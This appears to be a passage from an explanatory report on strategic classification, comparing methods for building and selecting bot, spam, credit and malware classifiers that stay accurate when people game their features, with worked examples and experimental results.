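In control weeks, participants got the same payment however they used their phones, and the app recorded their natural behavior. In other weeks, the app offered them money for one particular behavior, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers chose both the behavior and the rate at random. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) lists six possible rates for each behavior, two of them negative, and a weekly payment cap of 250 shillings, later raised to 1,000. The researchers also ran focus groups to find the best ways of manipulating each feature. They report that they exposed every new participant to a discussion of such methods, to imitate what people would eventually find out for themselves.

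To turn the responses into costs, the researchers assumed that each further change is harder than the last. If a person's natural level of some behavior is $x^0$, moving to $x$ costs them $\frac{1}{2}c(x - x^0)^2$. A payment of $\beta$ per unit is then worth chasing until the next unit costs more than $\beta$, which happens at

$$x = x^0 + \frac{\beta}{c}.$$

The more people respond to a given payment, the lower $c$ must be. For outgoing texts the estimate was 0.035, so paying one cent per text produces about 29 extra texts a week. For outgoing calls it was 0.48, so one cent per call produces about two extra calls a week. Incoming calls and texts were harder to manipulate than outgoing ones, and the average length of a call was almost impossible to manipulate, with $c$ at about 3 million.

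The estimates for single behaviors are rough. A simpler regression estimated a response of 24.5 extra texts for each cent of incentive, with a standard error of 16.1, although the researchers could firmly reject the idea that nobody responded to any of the incentives. Participants who described themselves as good with technology found manipulation 9% easier on average, and the person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as the person at the 10th.

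#### Building and testing the rule

An ordinary regression chooses the weights that would have worked best on natural behavior. The strategy-robust rule, as Björkegren and colleagues call it, chooses the weights that will work best after people have responded to those same weights:

$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\left(y_i - \alpha - \beta'\left(x_i^0 + C_i^{-1}\beta\right)\right)^2\right]$$

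Here $y_i$ is the payment person $i$ should get, $\alpha$ is a constant, $\beta$ is the list of weights, and $C_i$ records how hard it is for that person to change their behaviors. The term $C_i^{-1}\beta$ is the $\beta/c$ from above, computed for every behavior at once. Because $c$ differs between people in ways the rule's inputs don't capture, a large weight on an easily changed behavior adds noise to the predictions, so the minimization moves weight away from it.

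The researchers compared this strategy-robust rule with LASSO, a standard form of regression that drops weak features. They limited both to three features so that participants could read the rules on a small screen. For income, the LASSO rule paid 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and 0.065 cents for each incoming text, and deducted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. The strategy-robust rule kept most of the weight on outgoing calls (0.542 cents) and cut the deduction for outgoing texts to 0.107 cents. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which are somewhat harder to manipulate, and deducted 0.121 cents for each.

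In the final phase, participants received offers such as up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as high-income earners. Some saw only the offer, while others also saw the weights and got a calculator that showed what different behavior would earn. The table gives the root mean squared error in dollars, which is the typical gap between what a rule paid people and what it should have paid them. "All targets" also includes intelligence, marital status, technology skills and several measures of social and phone activity.

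| | Income, LASSO | Income, robust | All targets, LASSO | All targets, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural behavior | 3.57 | 3.58 | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Incentives, rule secret | 3.55 | 3.53 | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Incentives, rule disclosed | 3.68 | 3.48 | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Across all targets, the robust rules were 2% worse than LASSO on natural behavior and 11% better once participants knew the weights ($p = 0.021$). For income alone, the difference under disclosure could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.495$), since it comes from only 90 and 74 person-weeks. Compared with undisclosed LASSO rules, error was 23% higher when the LASSO rules were disclosed and 9.3% higher when robust rules were disclosed instead.

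Some of the results support Cofone and Strandburg. When participants didn't know the weights, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behavior went in the direction that the rule rewarded, so most of their guesses about how a rich or intelligent person uses a phone didn't help them. When they knew the weights, 75.4% did. Even then, they gamed the rules less than the cost model predicted. For the disclosed LASSO rules, the model predicted an error of \$7.78, but the actual error was \$4.64. Its prediction for the robust rules was much closer, at \$4.02 against an actual \$4.13.

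The 2% loss on natural behavior probably shouldn't reassure a lender much, because phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income. A rule that ignored the phone and paid everyone the same amount would have had only a slightly larger error, so there was little accuracy to lose, at least when predicting income. A lender whose features predict repayment well might have to give up more accuracy to resist gaming.

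A lender might also be unable to run an experiment like this, so Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to the payments, and built robust rules from the guesses. According to the online appendix, the predicted error of a disclosed income rule was \$3.88 with LASSO, \$3.64 with guessed costs and \$3.59 with measured costs. For intelligence, the guesses didn't help. These results are predictions from the cost model, and nobody tested the rules built from guesses on participants.

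### Equally accurate models can differ in gameability

In the Kenyan income rule, moving weight away from the behaviors that are easiest to manipulate raised the error on natural behavior by only one cent. The increase can be this small because many models can have nearly the same accuracy while using different weights and making different predictions about individuals, a property called model multiplicity.

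A model can often be made harder to game with little loss of accuracy because features overlap. Someone who gets many texts probably also sends and receives many in the evening, so a model can get much of the same information from either count. If one count is harder to manipulate, the model's builder can switch to it.

Multiplicity also arises without any overlap, because accuracy changes very slowly near its maximum. In the school example, lowering the weight on books from 1 to 0.8 reduces the AUC from 0.841 to 0.840, a difference too small to detect reliably with a validation set of a few thousand applicants. The same change raises the price of admission from \$283 to \$320. A school that insists on the highest AUC therefore accepts a 12% lower price for an improvement that may not be real.

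But sometimes one easily manipulated feature carries nearly all the information, and then no equally accurate alternative exists. Björkegren and colleagues simulated such a case with three features. An ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.25 on natural behavior and 4,198 after people responded to it. The strategy-robust rule had an error of 7.27 on natural behavior and 6.86 after people responded. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 10 on this data, so the robust rule prevented the very large error but lost most of the features' predictive value.

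Retraining didn't solve the problem in that simulation. Each new regression looked accurate on the behavior the previous one had produced, then failed when people adapted to the new one. The weight on the feature that was easiest to game kept switching between high and low, and had not settled after 1,000 rounds.

Gaming can improve predictions. If the people who can most easily change a behavior are also the ones the decision-maker is looking for, their extra effort helps identify them. A robust rule may then put more weight on a manipulable feature than an ordinary regression would. Cofone and Strandburg's informative signal rests on the same principle, but this effect is unlikely to help a platform whose best gamers are bot operators.

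### Why dropping the cheap features can backfire

Removing every feature that people can easily change makes a classifier harder to game but can discard useful information. Björkegren and colleagues found this in simulations, where in extreme cases LASSO was left with no feature predictive enough to use. They object that the approach treats each feature as either impossible or free to manipulate, when most are somewhere in between. The school would make the same mistake by removing books altogether. Its AUC would be 0.760, compared with 0.781 if it gave books a weight of 0.1, and getting admitted would cost just as much either way.

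Removing features can also make evasion easier, because the remaining ones get more weight. Suppose a spam filter blocks any message that scores above 5, and a message contains ten suspicious words worth one point each. The spammer has to replace five of them to get it through. If the provider reduces the filter to two of those words and refits it, each might be worth five points. The message still scores 10, but replacing one word is now enough. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, the hardness of evasion has fallen from five words to one.

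In this example all the words are equally easy to replace, and under that condition accuracy and resistance to gaming can improve together. Suppose a classifier adds up $k$ independent features that are equally informative and equally hard to change. The separation between the two groups, measured in standard deviations of the score, grows with $\sqrt{k}$, and so does the effort needed to move the score by one standard deviation. With 16 features instead of one, both are four times as large. Removing a feature therefore makes gaming harder only if that feature was easy to change compared with the ones that remain, and removing a hard-to-change feature to simplify the model can make gaming easier.

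### Must robustness cost accuracy?

Researchers who study image classifiers have long disagreed about whether the conflict is unavoidable, but it provably is in some constructed data. Suppose there are two equally common categories, and one feature that nobody can change identifies the right one 90% of the time. Another 100 weak features each average 0.3 in one category and −0.3 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Adding up the weak features gives the right answer 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can move each of them by 0.6, well within their normal variation, can make every case look like the other category, and accuracy drops to about 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the fixed feature stays at 90% whatever the attacker does. To do much better than 90% on unaltered data, a classifier has to rely on the weak features, which makes it vulnerable no matter how much data it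 has or how well it is trained.

The usual reply is that real images of different things, such as a cat and a dog, are much further apart than the tiny alterations researchers allow in their tests, so a classifier could in principle get every picture right along with all of its altered versions. If so, robust classifiers lose accuracy in practice because of imperfect training methods and too little data. *PRBench* doesn't settle the matter, since the training methods that preserved more accuracy there also gave less protection against worst-case changes.

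The reply is weaker for accounts and applicants, because they can change much more than a few pixels. If a bot can match real humans on every feature, the classifier has to either flag them all or let them all through. A classifier that separates them well today can do so only because the bots haven't made that change yet, and a platform that wants to protect against it has to give up some clean accuracy.

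How much accuracy a classifier must give up to resist gaming depends on how many human accounts have features that a bot could match. A platform could estimate this number from its own records before fitting any classifier, by checking for each human account whether any bot in the data could change its features to match. The estimate would depend on the interaction model and would miss bots the platform has never caught.

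## What rules are used to choose between accurate and less gameable classifiers?

Suppose a platform has built four bot detectors and measured the AUC and the gameable share of each on validation data. The numbers are invented, but those for A and C are close to the numbers for the two Twitter classifiers described earlier.

| Candidate | AUC | Gameable share |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 60% |
| B | 0.74 | 25% |
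| C | 0.72 | 10% |
| D | 0.57 | 0% |

Going down the table, the detectors become harder to game but less accurate, so the platform needs a selection rule to choose one based on both measures. Below, $a_i$ is the AUC of candidate $i$ and $s_i$ is its gameable share.

### Looking at one measure only

The usual rule is to take the highest AUC,

$$\max_i \; a_i,$$

which selects A. This rule assumes that nobody will game the detector, so it suits a one-off sweep through old accounts that their operators have no time to alter, or a task where nobody cares about the prediction.

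A cautious platform can instead refuse to use any feature that an account can change:

$$\max_i \; a_i \quad \text{subject to } f_i \text{ using only unchangeable features},$$

where $f_i$ is the classifier. This selects D. The gameable share is 0% by construction, so the platform needs no sampling and no solver. It does still have to decide which features are unchangeable, and it has to drop any that move as a downstream effect of something else, such as the link count on Twitter. Cheon and colleagues describe dropping every changeable feature as an extreme measure. The rule makes most sense when the fixed features predict well by themselves, or when the platform has no idea how much the others can move.

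The rule is also stricter than it needs to be. The Twitter model assumes that an account's tweet count can only go up. If a classifier treats a high tweet count as suspicious, tweeting more can only raise the account's bot score, so the operator gains nothing. Such a classifier uses a changeable feature safely, provided that operators can't lower the count, for example by deleting tweets. A platform that wants a gameable share of zero would do better to require a share of zero directly and allow any features. Every classifier built on unchangeable features would still qualify, so the best AUC on the list could only stay the same or rise.

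### Capping the gameable share

A cap selects the most accurate candidate whose gameable share is low enough:

$$\max_i \; a_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_i \le \varepsilon.$$

With a cap of 50% or 25%, the platform chooses B, and with a cap of 10% it chooses C. Cheon and colleagues used a cap to select classifiers in their Twitter experiment. Using a cap is practical even with hundreds of candidates because an account's reachable points don't depend on the classifier. As they point out, the platform can draw the sample once and run every candidate on the same points.

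In the mathematics of optimizing several goals at once, this is called the ε-constraint method. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), which applies it to engineering design, describes two ways a badly chosen cap fails. If the cap is too strict, no candidate satisfies it. Without D, for instance, the platform would have no classifier that met a 5% cap. If the cap is too loose, it has no effect, so a 70% cap selects A again.

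A small change in a cap can also cause a large change in accuracy. Lowering the cap from 10% to 9% moves the choice from C to D, so the platform gives up 15 points of AUC to remove one percentage point that it had been willing to accept. Either cap also rules out a candidate at 11% just as it does one at 90%. This makes sense if exceeding the cap causes a real failure, as when a team of reviewers can handle only a fixed number of evading bots. Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, recommend thinking about requirements in this way. Their example is memory, where a developer may want a model as small as possible or may only need one that fits on the device. A cap suits the second case because making the model smaller once it fits has no benefit.

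### Putting a price on gameability

A weighted sum subtracts a penalty for the gameable share from the AUC:

$$\max_i \; a_i - \lambda s_i.$$

The weight $\lambda$ is how many points of AUC the platform would give up to lower the gameable share by one point. At $\lambda = 0.1$, it would give up one point of AUC to lower the gameable share by ten points. The table shows the sum for each candidate at four weights, with the best candidate at each weight in bold.

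| $\lambda$ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | **0.754** | 0.738 | 0.719 | 0.570 |
| 0.1 | 0.700 | **0.715** | 0.710 | 0.570 |
| 0.5 | 0.460 | 0.615 | **0.670** | 0.570 |
| 2 | −0.440 | 0.240 | 0.520 | **0.570** |

The choice changes from A to B where the AUC lost equals the penalty saved, at $\lambda = 0.02/0.35$, or about 0.057. It changes to C at 0.133 and to D at 1.5. The platform doesn't need an exact weight, because C is the best choice across a wide range, from 0.14 to 1.5.

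The weighted sum has no sharp cutoffs, but it gives every percentage point of gameable share the same weight, whether the share falls from 60% to 59% or from 1% to 0%. That is reasonable if each evading bot does about the same harm to the platform, but less so if a few evading bots are a nuisance and many can swing a public debate.

If B is replaced with a candidate that has an AUC of 0.73 and a gameable share of 40%, a cap of 50% selects the new candidate, but no weight does. The candidate is more accurate than C and less gameable than A. It beats A only if $\lambda$ is above $0.03/0.20 = 0.15$, because below that its lower share doesn't make up for its lower AUC. But it beats C only if $\lambda$ is below $0.01/0.30$, or about 0.033.

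To see why, suppose the platform runs A on six days out of ten and C on the other four. The average AUC is then 0.744 and the average gameable share is 40%. This mix has the same share as the new candidate and a higher AUC, so its weighted sum is higher for any $\lambda$. The mix's sum is an average of A's and C's sums, so at least one of them must be as high as the mix's, and therefore higher than the new candidate's. The original B does not always score lower than A or C, because a mix of the two with a 25% share would have an AUC of only 0.732, below B's 0.74.

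On a graph of AUC against gameable share, the new candidate lies below the straight line from A to C, in a non-convex part of the trade-off. *Pseudoconvex Problems in Operational Decision Systems* (2026) describes missing such candidates as a general weakness of weighted sums that caps don't share. The cap method takes more computation, however. According to *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022), it has to solve a separate problem for each goal to find one solution, whereas a weighted sum solves only one problem. That matters if the platform trains a new classifier for each setting, but not if it is choosing among classifiers that already exist.

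The weighted sum can be right to pass over the new candidate, because a platform that can alternate between A and C should do that instead. But operators may notice the alternation and save their efforts for the days when A is running, in which case the average over days understates the gaming. A platform that must commit to one detector and can't accept a share above 50% has good reason to want the new candidate, even though the weighted sum can never select it.

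### Listing the candidates worth considering

Instead of fixing a cap or a weight in advance, the platform can first remove the candidates that nobody should want. Candidate $j$ dominates candidate $i$ if

$$a_j \ge a_i \quad \text{and} \quad s_j \le s_i,$$

with at least one of the two strictly better. A detector with an AUC of 0.71 and a gameable share of 30% would be out, since both B and C are more accurate and less gameable. The candidates that no other dominates form the Pareto front. A, B, C and D are all on it. If the replacement takes B's place, it is on the front too, even though no weight selects it.

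The front is based only on the assumption that higher AUC and lower gameable share are both good, so it doesn't determine which classifier to choose. It does show the trade-off at each step. Moving from A to B lowers AUC by 2 points and gameable share by 35. Moving from B to C lowers AUC by another 2 points and gameable share by 15, and moving from C to D lowers AUC by 15 points and gameable share by 10. Someone who had committed to a 9% cap on gameable share without seeing these trade-offs would probably want to reconsider.

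Karl and colleagues support this approach, arguing that people often can't say what trade-off they want until they know the alternatives. They would have experts look at the front and then decide. The argument is good when the people deciding have no stake in the outcome. But a team that already likes A can find a reason for A on the front, and an outsider will struggle to check that reason. A cap written down beforehand is easier to enforce.

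Measurement error also affects which candidates are on the Pareto front. With AUCs from a few hundred validation accounts, some candidates will be on it by luck and others will be wrongly left off. Karl and colleagues describe finding the undominated candidates on one part of the data, then rechecking on the test data which of them are still undominated.

### A weighted sum at work on spam and malware

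Zhang and colleagues used a weighted sum to choose features, in the study that supplied the hardness of evasion and weight evenness measures. Developers often cut down the number of features to save computation, and ordinary methods keep whichever subset predicts best. The researchers' concern was that a filter built on the best-predicting words might also be easier to evade. They chose the subset by solving

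$$\max_{\theta} \; G(\theta) + \lambda S(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{k=1}^{d}\theta_k = m,$$

where $\theta_k$ is 1 if feature $k$ is in the subset and 0 if not, $m$ is the number of features wanted, $G$ is the accuracy on unaltered data, and $S$ is the hardness of evasion. The plus sign appears because a high $S$ is good, whereas a high gameable share is bad.

Trying every subset is impossible, so they search one feature at a time. The forward version of their algorithm works like this:

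1. Start with no features.
2. For each feature not yet chosen, train a classifier on the chosen features plus that one. Estimate its $G$ and $S$ by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and measuring on the rest.
3. Divide $\lambda$ by the largest $S$ found in this round.
4. Add the feature that gives the highest weighted sum.
5. Repeat until there are $m$ features.

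The backward version starts with all the features and removes one per round. Neither version is certain to find the best subset, because neither reverses earlier choices.

To estimate $S$, the researchers attack every classifier that the algorithm trains. The simulated attacker alters a malicious case in whatever direction lowers its score fastest. Once the case gets past the classifier, the attacker moves it back towards the original as far as possible without being caught. The researchers run this search from both the malicious case and the nearest legitimate case, and keep the result that makes the smaller change to the malicious case. Choosing 100 words out of 500 requires testing 45,050 subsets, each with separate training and attacks. The researchers note that developers usually choose features offline, where a long running time matters less.

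Dividing $\lambda$ by the largest $S$ scales hardness to a maximum of 1, regardless of the number of features, which makes $\lambda$ easier to interpret. For example, if the hardest filter in a round takes ten changed words to evade and another takes nine, then at $\lambda = 0.5$ the one-word difference is worth five percentage points of accuracy.

Because of the division, however, adding a losing filter can change which of the others wins. Suppose one filter has an accuracy of 95% and a hardness of 10 words, and another has 93% and 12 words. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the 93% filter wins, by 1.43 to 1.37. Adding a useless filter with an accuracy of 40% and a hardness of 120 raises the largest $S$ tenfold, which shrinks the reward for hardness and puts the 95% filter ahead. Such extremes are unlikely within one round of the algorithm, where the filters differ by a single word, but they could arise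 if someone used the formula to compare very different classifiers.

#### Choosing the weight

For spam filtering, Zhang and colleagues looked for the highest $\lambda$ that reduced the share of spam caught in the absence of an attack by at most one percentage point. They expected a higher $\lambda$ to catch more spam under attack. They made the comparison with each filter's threshold set so that it wrongly blocked 1% of legitimate mail. Of the values 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, they selected 0.5 for spam, and they used 0.9 for malware.

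The tolerance acts as a cap on lost performance instead of gameability. For the four bot detectors, a tolerance of one point of AUC allows only A, two points also allow B, and four points also allow C. Many organizations will find it easier to say how much accuracy they can give up than to set an exchange rate between accuracy and gameability.

#### Spam

The spam data came from a public collection of 25,220 legitimate emails and 50,199 spam messages. The researchers reduced a dictionary of more than 20,000 words to the 500 most informative, and used a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that adds up weighted features. They ran the experiment five times, each with 2,500 training emails and 2,500 test emails. The simulated spammer could change up to 20 words per message by disguising suspicious words or inserting innocent ones. One version of the spammer knew the filter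 exactly, and the other had only an imitation of it.

When nobody attacked, the ordinary method sometimes did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Under attack, the weighted sum caught significantly more spam in every comparison, for subsets of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words and for both kinds of spammer. Accuracy suffered surprisingly little given how heavily the formula weights hardness, probably because of overlap between words.

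A spammer with only an imitation of an improved filter could still evade the real one almost every time by changing up to 20 words, as long as the spammer knew which words the real filter used.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether weight evenness could replace $S$, so that they wouldn't need to simulate attacks. Across 200 linear classifiers, the two measures were almost uncorrelated. A platform that included weight evenness in a weighted sum would therefore sacrifice accuracy for something that has little to do with how many words a spammer must change.

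#### Malware in PDF files

The malware experiment used 5,591 legitimate and 5,993 malicious PDF files. Each of the 114 features counted how often a particular structural keyword appeared in a file. The classifier was a nonlinear SVM, and the algorithm started with the full feature set and worked backwards by removing features. An attacker can easily add objects to a PDF, but removing them without corrupting the file is hard, so the simulated attacker could only add keywords, up to 50 of them.

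The weighted sum again did better on average under attack, but the evidence is weaker. Results varied more between the ten runs, perhaps because each used only 500 training files. Against an attacker who knew the classifier, few of the differences were statistically significant. The gap was wider against an attacker with an imitation of the classifier, and it was significant for subsets of 23, 46 and 68 keywords once the attacker could add more than three, but not for the subset of 91.

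The algorithm mostly kept keywords that are more common in malicious files. The attacker can only add keywords, so they can't remove these from a file that already has too many. This selection follows the same principle as treating a high tweet count as suspicious, although no one built that principle into the algorithm. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could look for such features directly and skip the simulated attacks.

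Both experiments compare the weighted sum with ordinary selection of the same number of features. They don't show that a 100-word filter chosen by the weighted sum is harder to evade than the full 500-word filter. It may well not be, since removing features can make evasion easier. The final test also uses the same attack model that guided the selection. A spammer with other tricks, such as putting the text in an image, might do equally well against filters chosen by either method.

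### Choosing by accuracy after gaming

The gameable share counts predictions that subjects could overturn, but what the platform ultimately cares about is how many mistakes it makes once they have tried. It can select on that directly:

$$\max_i \; \Pr\left[f_i(\Delta_i(x)) = y\right],$$

where $y$ is the true category and $\Delta_i(x)$ is what a subject with features $x$ turns them into when facing classifier $i$. No cap or weight is necessary, because accuracy and gaming now count in the same unit. In exchange, the platform has to predict $\Delta_i$, which means knowing what subjects want and what changes cost them.

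AUC and gameable share aren't enough to apply this rule to the four detectors. If bots' and humans' scores follow bell curves, as in the school example, and the platform sets each threshold to flag 10% of humans, then out of 1,000 bots, A catches 389, B 355, C 324 and D 151. If humans also don't react, and the gameable shares in the table hold at these thresholds, the number of bots still caught depends on how many operators with a gameable flag choose to overturn it.

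| Candidate | None of them do | Half do | All do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **389** | 272 | 156 |
| B | 355 | **311** | 266 |
| C | 324 | 308 | **292** |
| D | 151 | 151 | 151 |

A is the best choice if fewer than about 24% of these operators act, B if between 24% and 55% do, and C if more do. D is never the best. Even if A loses all its gameable flags, it still catches slightly more bots than D, which has a gameable share of 0% but catches very few bots to begin with.

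#### The game between the school and the applicants

Hardt and colleagues built their theory around this rule, as a game between a decision-maker and its subjects. Changing a feature is worth it to an applicant only if the change costs less than 2, so the decision-maker can work out who would be accepted under any classifier and look for the one with the fewest mistakes. The decision-maker judges mistakes by applicants' original features, so buying books doesn't make an applicant more deserving.

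Suppose that children from homes with more than 100 books succeed and the others don't, and that a book costs 0.01 on this scale, so a family will buy up to 199 to get its child admitted. If the school requires 101 books, every family can qualify and the rule is useless. If it requires 300, a family that starts with 101 will buy the 199 it needs, but a family that starts with 100 won't buy 200. The school then makes no mistakes, although nearly all the families it admits may have had to buy books that nobody will read.

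This trick works whenever the cost of a change is the difference between the costs of two states:

$$c(x, x') = \max\{0,\; c_2(x') - c_1(x)\}.$$

Here $c_1$ depends on the features a subject starts with and $c_2$ on the features they end up with. Hardt and colleagues call such costs separable. An applicant who decides to change will move to the accepted state with the lowest $c_2$, so the school loses nothing by also accepting every state with a higher $c_2$. It therefore only needs to find a threshold on $c_2$. For each threshold, their algorithm counts the mistakes in the training data, assuming that everyone who can reach the threshold will get in, and it returns the threshold with the fewest mistakes. They prove that with enough data, the accuracy of the resulting classifier comes as close as desired to the best that any classifier could achieve in the game.

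Under a linear cost of this kind, each feature's weight in the classifier is the cost of raising it, and the data affect only the threshold. A feature that predicts perfectly but costs nothing to change therefore gets no weight. This is because separable costs let applicants offset the cost of raising one feature by lowering another, as if a family could sell its books to pay for coaching. Where people can't do that, the rule discards useful information. For general cost functions, however, Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so no known method is fast enough on large problems.

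The researchers tested the algorithm on 7,076 user tips, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian site for recommending places. They assigned costs by hand to 15 features according to how much business a spammer would lose by changing them. Removing a web link or phone number has a high cost because the message then no longer serves its purpose, while adding words has a low cost. They simulated the spammers' responses and deliberately gave the algorithm a wrong version of the cost function. The algorithm beat an ordinary linear SVM even when spammers gamed only a little.

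Hardt and colleagues often got even better results with a hybrid, which mixed the SVM's weights into the assumed costs. The classifier then used both the data on each feature and the assumed cost of changing it. This is a practical answer to the oddity above, but the theory doesn't determine how much of the SVM to mix in.

In this game, everyone wants the same outcome equally. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2021) lets subjects differ in which label they want and how much they want it. An evasion attack, in which every subject wants to be misclassified, is then a special case of the same game. The paper also shows when a computer can find the best linear classifier for the training data in reasonable time. It can do so if a given change is equally hard for everyone and the subjects who should be rejected want acceptance more than those who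 should be accepted. Bot detection may meet the second condition, since bot operators have more at stake than most users. Lending often won't, because many good borrowers want the loan badly.

#### Nonlinear classifiers

Most of this research concerns linear classifiers, for which a formula can give the subject's best response. For a neural network, the best response must be found by search, which is difficult because a subject gains nothing from a change until it crosses the boundary. An existing shortcut is to assume that subjects want the highest possible score rather than just acceptance. Some simulated subjects then move much too far past the boundary, while others who could have crossed it do not move.

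Geary, Gao and Gouk (2025), in *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers*, proposed a better search, and the same researchers extended it the following year. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, write the subject's problem as

$$\min_{x'} \; c(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x') \ge 0 \;\text{ and }\; c(x, x') < 2,$$

where $h$ is the network's score and acceptance starts at zero. In other words, the subject looks for the cheapest change that works and forgets about it if it costs too much. Their method, a Lagrangian dual, attaches a penalty to breaking either condition and keeps adjusting the penalties while it searches for a cheap change. Afterwards it checks the answer, and if the change doesn't work or costs too much, the subject stays put.

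That final check ensures that every case the search games really is gameable, though the search can still miss some. So if two checked searches run on the same classifier, the one that games more cases is closer to the true number. On Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset of borrowers, the shortcut gamed 5.0% of cases against a small neural network and the new search gamed 20.9%, so a lender who relied on the shortcut would have badly underestimated the problem. The new search gamed more cases than the shortcut in eight of nine datasets for the neural network and in all nine for a linear model.

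Geary and colleagues then used the search in training. When the classifier's parameters $\theta$ change, the error $\ell$ changes directly, and it also changes because subjects respond differently:

$$\frac{d\ell}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \Delta}\,\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \theta}.$$

An older training method leaves out the last term. At each step it treats the subjects' altered features as fixed and adjusts the classifier to them. The new method includes the term, so it can move the boundary to account for where subjects will go. The table gives the post-gaming accuracy of a small neural network, in percent, for six of the nine datasets.

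| Dataset | Ordinary training | Older method, shortcut | Older method, new search | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Customer Churn | 80.8 | 67.6 | 81.3 | **85.5** |
| Give Me Some Credit | 61.2 | 56.4 | 60.8 | **64.2** |
| Houses | 93.3 | 93.2 | 95.1 | **96.0** |
| HR Analytics | 78.8 | **80.3** | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| mobile c36 | 62.2 | 63.6 | **86.0** | 64.5 |
| Statlog | **71.0** | 68.0 | 69.5 | **71.0** |

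Geary and colleagues write that the new method is consistently more accurate, which overstates the results. It came first on six of the nine datasets, tied with ordinary training on Statlog, came last on HR Analytics, and lost by more than 21 points on mobile c36. Some of its wins are small, and the paper's error bars, described as 95% confidence intervals, appear to be only about half as wide as they should be. On Statlog, for example, all the percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests 200 test cases. A 95% interval would then be about ±6.3 points instead of the stated ±3.2. With wider intervals, the lead over the next best method is convincing for Bank Customer Churn and Give Me Some Credit but doubtful for the other four datasets where the new method came first.

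Training against the shortcut was worse than ignoring gaming on six of the nine datasets, and 13 points worse on Bank Customer Churn. Selecting for post-gaming accuracy can therefore reduce that accuracy if the model of the subject is poor. The new search represents the game more faithfully, but these experiments still use a crude game in which every feature can be changed and the cost of a change depends only on its distance. An earlier study of the same credit data let borrowers change only some of their features.

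A classifier that is accurate when people game it can be inaccurate when they don't. In one of Geary and colleagues' demonstrations on artificial data, a network trained to expect gaming classified the original points poorly and accepted all the deserving ones only after they had moved. They warn that such classifiers make honest people choose between manipulating their data and being wrongly rejected. A family with 150 books faces the same choice when the school requires 300.

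## How can a gameable classifier pass a robustness check?

A platform that caps the gameable share has to apply the cap to the reported share, the one its own check finds. The actual share, measured under the most faithful available model of what accounts can change, may be much higher. The gap can come from a convex relaxation, which replaces the real set of possible changes with a larger set that is easier to compute with but may dilute the changes that work. In Cheon and colleagues' Twitter experiment, a check based on a convex relaxation reported a gameable share of 0.0% for a classifier whose actual share was 57.1%. The gap can also come from a check that tests the wrong changes or misses the ones that work. A classifier with a low actual share may still be useless because it flags almost nothing.

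### Testing the wrong changes

Suppose a lender compares two credit models by how many rejections applicants could overturn. Model P would approve a certain rejected applicant if they had five open credit accounts but only three accounts in total, which is impossible. Model Q would approve the same applicant if they gave "home improvement" as the purpose of the loan, which anyone can write on a form. A check that varies every number freely but never changes the loan purpose will classify P as gameable and Q as secure, so the lender will pick the wrong model.

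*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) uses the rule about accounts as an example of a feature constraint, a condition that every real record meets. Some constraints limit a single feature. Others relate features to each other, like the joint constraints in the Twitter model. In phishing data, for instance, a hostname cannot be longer than the web address that contains it. Most earlier attacks on tabular data ignored these relationships. A standard botnet dataset has 360 constraints, including one that prevents an attacker from reducing the number of connections.

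#### How a search can respect the constraints

Many searches work like Zhang and colleagues' simulated attacker, which moves in whatever direction helps it fastest. They find that direction from the gradient, which measures how much the score moves when each feature changes slightly. Left to itself, such a search could easily arrive at five open accounts out of three. Researchers therefore turn each constraint into a penalty. For the rule about accounts, the penalty is

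$$\max(0,\; \text{open accounts} - \text{total accounts}),$$

which is 0 for any possible applicant and 2 for the impossible one above. The search then looks for the altered record $x'$ that maximizes

$$\ell(h(x'), y) - \sum_i \text{penalty}_i(x'),$$

where $h$ is the classifier, $y$ is the true category and $\ell$ measures how wrong the classifier is.

The two parts of this formula can conflict, and the early version of the search often failed to satisfy both. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) improved the search. Their version takes shorter steps when progress stalls, starts from a random nearby point as well as from the original record, and after each step recalculates any feature that the others determine. They combined it with a genetic search, which needs no gradient. The genetic search keeps a population of altered records and breeds new ones from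 those that best fool the classifier, stay close to the original and obey the constraints.

#### What happens without the constraints

The effect of ignoring constraints depends on how the check treats impossible records. If it counts them as successful gaming, it overstates the gameable share. Simonetto and colleagues count them as failures, because a real lender may have a monitoring system that quarantines such records. A search that ignores constraints then makes the classifier look robust. LowProFool, an older gradient search that ignores relationships between features, reduced the share of cases caught in only one of ten phishing and credit tests, by 0.3 percentage points. The improved search reduced it in all ten, by 11 to 83 points.

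One might hope that an unconstrained check would at least rank the candidates correctly. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Tabular Bench*, tested this with more than 200 neural networks for tasks that included credit scoring, phishing and botnet detection. Among networks with ordinary training, they found no relation between robustness to unconstrained attacks and robustness to constrained ones. They did find one for three of the five network designs after adversarial training on a mixture of real and synthetic data. (Adversarial training means training on altered cases labeled with the right answer.)

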